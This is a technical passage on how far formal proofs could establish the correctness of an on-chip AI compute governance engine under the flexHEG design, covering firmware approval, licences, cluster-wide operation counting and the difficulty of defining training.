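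At a hundred lines an hour, one person would need more than six weeks of full-time work to read the 26,000 trusted lines behind the libsignal proofs. As Leip points out, describing the processor is one-time work that many programs can share, so reviewers of a second program would have less to read. Each government in a flexHEG agreement would probably still want its own experts to read everything once.

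Writing the specification early can save some of that effort. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a rule for the Monad blockchain meant to ensure that users could pay their transaction fees. The team began modelling the rule in Rocq when it was only a design document. Within a few weeks, they found a mistake in the rule while attempting the proof, before anyone had written the code.

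## How much of an on-chip governance engine could be proved correct

The flexHEG proposal has a detailed design and some pseudocode, but no finished engine to prove correct. The design is specific enough to identify, for each component, a theorem that developers could state, the closest existing proof and the assumptions the theorem would need.

### The guarantee processor and its surroundings

Petrie and Aarne keep the guarantee processor separate from the accelerator, the chip that does the AI computation. Outsiders can audit a small open-source processor more easily, and publishing its design would not reveal the accelerator maker's trade secrets. The guarantee processor would need a reliable clock, a random number generator, hardware for public-key cryptography and enough memory for months of logs. Ideally it would also be as fast as one of the 192 processing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell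 chip, so that it could repeat a sample of the accelerator's calculations.

The guarantee processor could get information about a job from the accelerator's memory, the programs sent to it, its traffic with other accelerators, its performance counters or its power use. An owner could falsify some of these more easily than others, so it helps to compare several. In the stronger version of the design, the guarantee processor controls the only path for data into and out of the accelerator, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock. They favour putting it in the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the cluster, because an operator can replace that part with another manufacturer's.

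The enclosure is a separate component. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which may be enough to verify past use. Limits on future use require a tamper-responsive enclosure, whose sensors trigger the destruction of the chip or its keys. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect formal verification to help much more with the processor's logic and firmware than with physical defences.

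Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing the guarantee processor as a reusable circuit block would take 10 to 40 person-years. They allow about 20 more for a language that describes workloads and a system that checks the descriptions, and 4 for basic rule checks. Their task lists include testing and staged attacks but no machine-checked proof.

### What exists in late 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms and places flexHEG among those that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Requiring several parties to approve a training run ranks lower, as speculative. The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power use from outside the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and wide deployment would take another four years.

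Later work in 2026 covers parts of the problem. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to slow a chip's memory system on command, but it tests them only in simulation and assumes that nobody can alter the hardware. *WADJET* (2026) presents an architecture, with experiments, for authorising whole jobs on accelerators built from reprogrammable chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design without a guarantee processor, in which devices would record hashes of everything that enters or leaves a data centre so that auditors could later demand the matching data. It estimates that a small team would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

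Existing chips have some of the components of a governance engine. NVIDIA's H100 counts operations and can sign reports about its firmware, but Ansari notes that its designers meant the counters for debugging and that firmware can access them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that current hardware can protect a model's weights without purpose-built governance chips.

### Approving an update

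Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for deciding whether enough parties have approved new firmware. In shortened form, it reads:

```
accept(firmware, signatures, signers, k):
    h = hash(firmware)
    valid = empty set
    for (name, sig) in signatures:
        if name not in signers: skip
        if name in valid: skip
        if verify(h, sig, signers[name]):
            add name to valid
            if size(valid) >= k: return true
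    return false
```

The table `signers` gives each authorised name a public key, and $k$ is the number of approvals required. Let $V$ be the set of authorised names for which the submitted list contains a valid signature on this firmware. For every firmware file, list and table, and for every $k \ge 1$, developers could prove that

$$\text{accept} = \text{true} \iff |V| \ge k.$$

The proof shows that after each entry that does not end the loop, `valid` contains exactly the authorised names with a valid signature so far, and there are fewer than $k$ of them. A name that appears twice counts once, and an invalid signature does not prevent a later valid one from counting. If the loop runs to the end, `valid` equals $V$, so $V$ has fewer than $k$ names and false is the right answer. The theorem needs $k \ge 1$ because when $k = 0$ an empty list has enough valid signatures, but the function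 rejects it. AWS's proof that its wildcard loop agrees with a short definition is a harder example of the same kind.

The parties, however, want to know that at least $k$ of them approved, which the function does not guarantee. Suppose states A, B and C share control, an update needs two approvals, and someone has entered A's key under both A and C. State A signs the firmware once and submits that signature under both names. Both copies pass because the signature covers the firmware's hash but not the signer's name. The theorem still holds, but the update goes through with only one state's approval.

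Developers could add a check that no two names share a key and prove that it works. The theorem would then apply to a count of different keys. It would still assume that a different party holds each key, that no one has stolen a key or can forge a signature, and that no one can find two firmware files with the same hash.

An update may also change who can approve later updates, and new firmware could replace `accept`. A proof about the current function does not cover its replacement, so the parties would want a new proof before they sign.

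### Old releases, licences and secret extensions

The function also accepts a release that everyone signed two years ago, even if that release has a known flaw. The design handles this outside the function, through rollback protection and licences.

For rollback protection, let $m_t$ be the version number in the device's secure memory at time $t$. The properties to prove are

$$m_{t+1} \ge m_t \quad\text{and}\quad \text{the device runs } f \text{ at time } t \ \Rightarrow\ \text{version}(f) > m_t.$$

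The device also has to raise the stored number after an update, or it will still accept the previous release. The proof would assume that the signed hash covers the version number and that nobody can reset the memory. The proof of Knox's PIN device is a useful precedent because it covers a stored counter even when an attacker cuts the power.

Rollback protection does not force an owner to install anything, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips stop working without a current licence. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call this offline licensing. Each licence $\ell$ has an expiry time and a minimum firmware version, and the theorem would be

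$$\text{the chip runs at time } t \ \Rightarrow\ \exists\,\ell:\ \text{valid}(\ell) \,\land\, t \le \text{expiry}(\ell) \,\land\, \text{version} \ge \text{minimum}(\ell).$$

This assumes a clock that the owner cannot slow down. If the device counts processor cycles instead, an owner can leave the chip idle and keep the unused licence time for later. An owner who renews a three-month licence the day before version 8 appears can also stay on version 7 for almost three months.

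Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a licence check small enough to repeat thousands of times across an accelerator. Each block has a usage allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on. A valid licence raises it, each operation lowers it by one, and the block stops its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero. If $G$ is the total granted since power-on, $U$ the number of operations performed and $a$ the allowance, then at all times

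$$a = G - U \ge 0, \quad\text{so}\quad U \le G.$$

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, which makes it a good candidate for a complete proof. To stop an owner from reusing a licence, the block issues a random 128-bit number that the licence must match. The chance that a new number repeats any of 36 trillion earlier ones is about $10^{-25}$, provided the random number generator works. The proof would cover only operations that pass through a block, so auditors would have to check the chip's layout for paths that bypass every block.

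Proofs about a device cannot prevent its approvers from deceiving each other. If the approvers cannot all agree on a firmware update, Aarne and Petrie would let some of them extend the life of the current firmware, since otherwise every chip would lock. Some approvers could then sign a stricter update in public and secretly sign an extension of the old firmware for their own data centres. A device that receives the extension cannot detect that the update exists.

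One remedy they suggest is to keep each approver's key in a guarantee processor that refuses to sign conflicting releases. Let $n$ be the number of approvers, $A$ the set who signed the update and $E$ the set who signed the extension. Then

$$|A| + |E| > n \ \Rightarrow\ A \cap E \ne \emptyset,$$

so at least one approver must have signed both, which the signing device would have refused to do. If every approver has to sign each update, this works even when a single signature is enough for an extension. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

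### From signed rules to a decision

The parties would sign the rules as a string of bytes, and every device must read the same policy from the same bytes. Let encode turn a policy into bytes and decode turn bytes into a policy. The parser's developers could prove that

$$\text{decode}(\text{encode}(C)) = C \quad\text{and}\quad \text{decode}(b) = C \ \Rightarrow\ \text{encode}(C) = b.$$

The first property means that no policy changes on its way to the chip. The second means that each policy has only one valid encoding, so the device rejects malformed input that resembles a policy. Jitk includes a proof of the first property for its bytecode, whereas Cedar's parser has only tests. Ordinary computers could translate the written rules into bytes, so the chip would need only a much smaller parser. Each government would then have to confirm that the bytes match the text it approved.

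The evaluator has the strongest precedents. AWS proved the functional correctness of an evaluator for a much richer rule language, and CertFC's proof covers C code written for very small devices. An evaluator on a chip should also have a proved limit on its time and memory, which is easier to prove for a language without loops.

A theorem about the whole device would be more useful to the parties than separate theorems about its parts. The lightbulb proof suggests its form. If $C_t$ is the policy in force at time $t$, $\mu_t$ the stored data and $\sigma_j$ the request for job $j$, then

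$$\text{the device starts } j \text{ at time } t \ \Rightarrow\ \text{spec}(C_t, \sigma_j, \mu_t) = \text{allow}.$$

If the proof extends to the device's output wires, it also covers the last piece of code between the engine and the accelerator. The proof would still assume that $\sigma_j$ describes the job accurately.

Other programs on the guarantee processor must not be able to change the policy or the stored data. seL4's integrity theorem rules this out as long as no device writes directly to the engine's memory. That assumption needs checking here because the guarantee processor would use direct memory access to read from the accelerator. The designers could make this path one-way and prove from the circuit that no signal from the accelerator can alter the engine's memory. If the processor ran only one program, as Parfait's devices do, it might not need a kernel.

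### Signatures, encrypted links and reports

For signature checking, a proof would show that the code gives the answer the published standard requires on every input. Several cryptographic libraries have such proofs, though some of libcrux's rested on faulty specifications. No proof of the code can show that forgery is infeasible, because that depends on unproved assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Petrie and Aarne want signature methods that would also resist quantum computers.

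AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts and authenticates data, would protect the links between accelerators. It becomes insecure if a sender reuses a message number, called a nonce, with the same key. Developers could prove that the device numbers its messages in sequence and stops before the numbers run out. The count can safely restart after a power cut, because each guarantee processor generates a new random key for every session.

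It is harder to prove that every accepted message came from the device it names. Each sender shares one key with all its receivers to save work, so an attacker who takes over a receiver can forge messages from the sender. The theorem must therefore assume that no attacker has taken over any device with the key. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past messages with a private key, which would expose these forgeries.

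Attestation needs a theorem that if a signed report passes the check for a device's public key, then that device was running the stated firmware and reached the stated decision. The theorem would have to assume that the private key never leaves the enclosure and that the public key belongs to a genuine device. Each party that monitors production could publish its own table of keys, so that others can check the second assumption by comparing the tables. Cerisier comes closest to proving such a theorem, though its proof concerns programs on one modelled machine.

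### Counting operations across a cluster

In the example rule, `context.ops` has to include the work of every accelerator that contributed to a model. Petrie and Aarne give each interlock a log with one entry per accelerator. The interlock raises its own accelerator's entry as work proceeds, and it sends the whole log along with any data. The receiver merges that log with its own by keeping the larger count for each accelerator. The total is the sum of the entries.

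Separate entries for each accelerator prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would return a total of 3,000, and A would add it to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, B returns a log with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A keeps its own entry at 2,000, adds B's 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000.

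Let $c_s(e)$ be the number of operations that accelerator $s$ had performed at moment $e$. Write $e \to j$ if data from that moment could have influenced what accelerator $j$ now holds. If $L_j[s]$ is the entry for $s$ in $j$'s log, the invariant is

$$L_j[s] = \max_{e \to j} c_s(e), \qquad \text{total}_j = \sum_s L_j[s].$$

Local work raises only the accelerator's own entry, which preserves the invariant. When $j$ receives data, everything that influenced the sender can now influence $j$, and the larger of the two entries is the maximum over both histories. The nearest precedent is Chapar, a verified data store whose guarantee also concerns cause and effect between machines.

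Large outputs complicate this, because an accelerator may keep computing after its interlock has sent the log but before all the data have left. The interlock can add a margin $b$ to its own count in advance and stop the output if the accelerator exceeds that margin. Each entry may then be too high by up to $b$ but never too low. The error does not build up as data pass back and forth, because receivers take the maximum of the entries rather than adding them.

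Each count has 12 bytes, so it can reach $2^{96}-1$, about $7.9 \times 10^{28}$. At the H100's peak rate of roughly $2 \times 10^{15}$ simple operations a second, one chip would need more than a million years to overflow it. A million chips would together pass that number in about 15 months, which could happen if the rule permits large jobs. A 12-byte total would then wrap round to a small number and appear to be under the limit. A 16-byte total can't overflow with up to four billion entries, and developers would have to notice this difference to complete the proof.

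The proof also requires every accelerator to have a different identifier. If two accelerators shared an identifier, the log would keep only the larger of their counts.

The most important assumption is that each interlock has an accurate measure of how much its own accelerator has done. Petrie and Aarne assume this and suggest getting the measure from performance counters, inspection of the accelerator's programs or estimates from power use. If the local counts are wrong, a log that has been proved correct will still add them up correctly, but the total will be wrong.

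An owner could also save a partly trained model, reload it as outside data and restart the count from zero. The interlock would therefore log a hash of incoming data, and either an auditor would have to vouch for the data or the device would hold it for months. With a limit of $10^{26}$ operations and a three-month delay, reaching $10^{27}$ would take ten runs and nine delays, or more than two years.

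The parties must also agree on what to count. If they count only what an accelerator sends, one that spends weeks generating training examples without sending any adds nothing to the total.

### Why "is this workload training a model?" resists specification

By Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, no checker can decide correctly for every program whether it has a given property of what programs compute, if some programs have that property and others lack it. For example, a job that first runs a program $M$ and then trains a model will reach the training only if $M$ finishes. A checker that could always tell whether a job trains a model would therefore reveal whether $M$ finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every $M$.

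Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this matters for accelerators. It probably matters less than it first appears, because the theorem applies to a checker that must answer correctly for every possible program. A chip's checker can reject programs it cannot analyse, as Linux's eBPF verifier does. Developers could also declare every operation in advance, which suits a model that always performs the same steps. But in many current models, the parts of the network used are determined only as the model runs. For those, the guarantee processor could log each operation as it happens and check what the job did, without having to predict it.

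The accelerator must still do what the developer declared. The guarantee processor could recompute randomly chosen operations and compare the results. If a fraction $f$ of the declared operations are false and it checks $m$ of them independently, it misses all the false ones with probability

$$(1-f)^m.$$

If 1 percent of the items are false and the processor checks 500 at random, the chance that it finds none of the false ones is about 0.7 percent. Developers could prove this bound, assuming the owner cannot predict the sample or falsify what the processor reads.

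Defining training is harder. A rule could define it as gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers in the direction that reduces its error. The engine could detect that pattern in a log of operations. But weather forecasters use similar methods to fit their simulations to observations, and developers can train a model without gradients by making random changes and keeping the ones that help. The rule would therefore block some harmless jobs and miss some training, even if the engine applied it perfectly.

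A statistical classifier needs examples of training instead of a definition. According to Ansari, classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy when nobody was trying to fool them, but no one has systematically tested them against evasion. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs and a classifier misclassifies 5 percent of each kind, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. A proof could show that the chip runs the published classifier exactly, but not that the classifier is right about a particular job. Better measurements may help, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) examines physical signals as a possible source.

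Some rules depend on a user's purpose, which no measurement on the chip can reveal. As Petrie and colleagues point out, a search for security holes looks the same whether the user means to fix or exploit them. Partly for this reason, they doubt that a device could check compliance fully automatically.

It is easier to check rules that restrict what a job is able to do. A chip could offer developers only a fixed set of operations for running approved models, with no way to change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If $w$ stands for the weights, the property is

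$$w_{\text{after}} = w_{\text{before}} \quad \text{for every job,}$$

which resembles seL4's integrity theorem. The number of connected accelerators and the total operation count are also precise enough to specify. The cost is that developers have to fit their work to the permitted operations.

### General-purpose logic or a small rule language

Petrie and Aarne list the ability to run general-purpose logic as their first technical requirement. AI methods change quickly, and future rules may depend on things nobody measures today, such as a model's score on a safety test taken during training. A small rule language cannot handle a new kind of measurement unless the parties extend its specification and redo part of the proof.

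If each policy update is a new program, each one needs its own proof. Writing policies in a small language avoids this, because one proof of the evaluator covers every policy. An SMT solver can also compare each update with the rules it replaces. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) cites DARPA's HACMS programme as evidence that software without exploitable bugs is possible, but the HACMS results are better evidence for small, stable components than for general-purpose code that changes every few months.

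A small language would also make it easier to limit future rules. In Dalrymple's original vision, the rules on a chip would restrict later rules, so that no update could, for example, force owners to report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible in early versions, because it needs a permanent layer of firmware that is correct from the start and a language flexible enough for future policies but simple enough to define terms such as "backdoor".

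One limit of this kind looks achievable. Aarne and Petrie describe a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. In a language like Cedar, an update passes if no request satisfies

$$\text{old} \land \neg\,\text{new}.$$

The party proposing the update could run the solver and attach a certificate, so the device would only have to check the certificate. The same test could protect a baseline of computing that no update may take away, if it compared each update with that baseline instead of the old rules. For unrestricted programs, Rice's theorem rules out a test that always gives the right answer. A ratchet also blocks any update that closes a loophole, which is a serious drawback.

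The two approaches can be combined. A small proved language could make the decisions, while separate general-purpose programs measure the job and supply values such as `context.ops`. A new kind of measurement would then add a field to the request without changing the evaluator. With isolation like seL4's, a faulty measuring program could cause a wrong decision by supplying a false number, but it could not rewrite the rules or start a job itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a parameter within set limits could need fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. Similarly, changing the rules could need fewer signatures than replacing the firmware.

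### A rough estimate of the proof effort

Suppose the engine has 3,000 lines of code, covering the parser, evaluator, update and licence checks, operation log and signed reports. Judging by earlier projects, each line would need 5 to 20 lines of proof. SymCert's developer wrote about 345 lines of proof a day. CompCert's team averaged about 48, counting the time they spent writing the compiler itself. The table is a rough illustration, not a forecast, and assumes 220 working days a year.

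| Proof lines per line of code | Total lines of proof | Time at SymCert's pace | Time at CompCert's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15,000 | 0.2 person-years | 1.4 person-years |
| 20 | 60,000 | 0.8 person-years | 5.7 person-years |

Even the highest figure is well below the 10 to 40 person-years that Petrie and Aarne expect for designing the processor, and AI-written proofs could lower the estimate. But the estimate leaves out proofs of the kernel, the cryptographic library and the circuit, some of which developers could reuse from existing projects. It also leaves out the time governments would need to agree on the specification.
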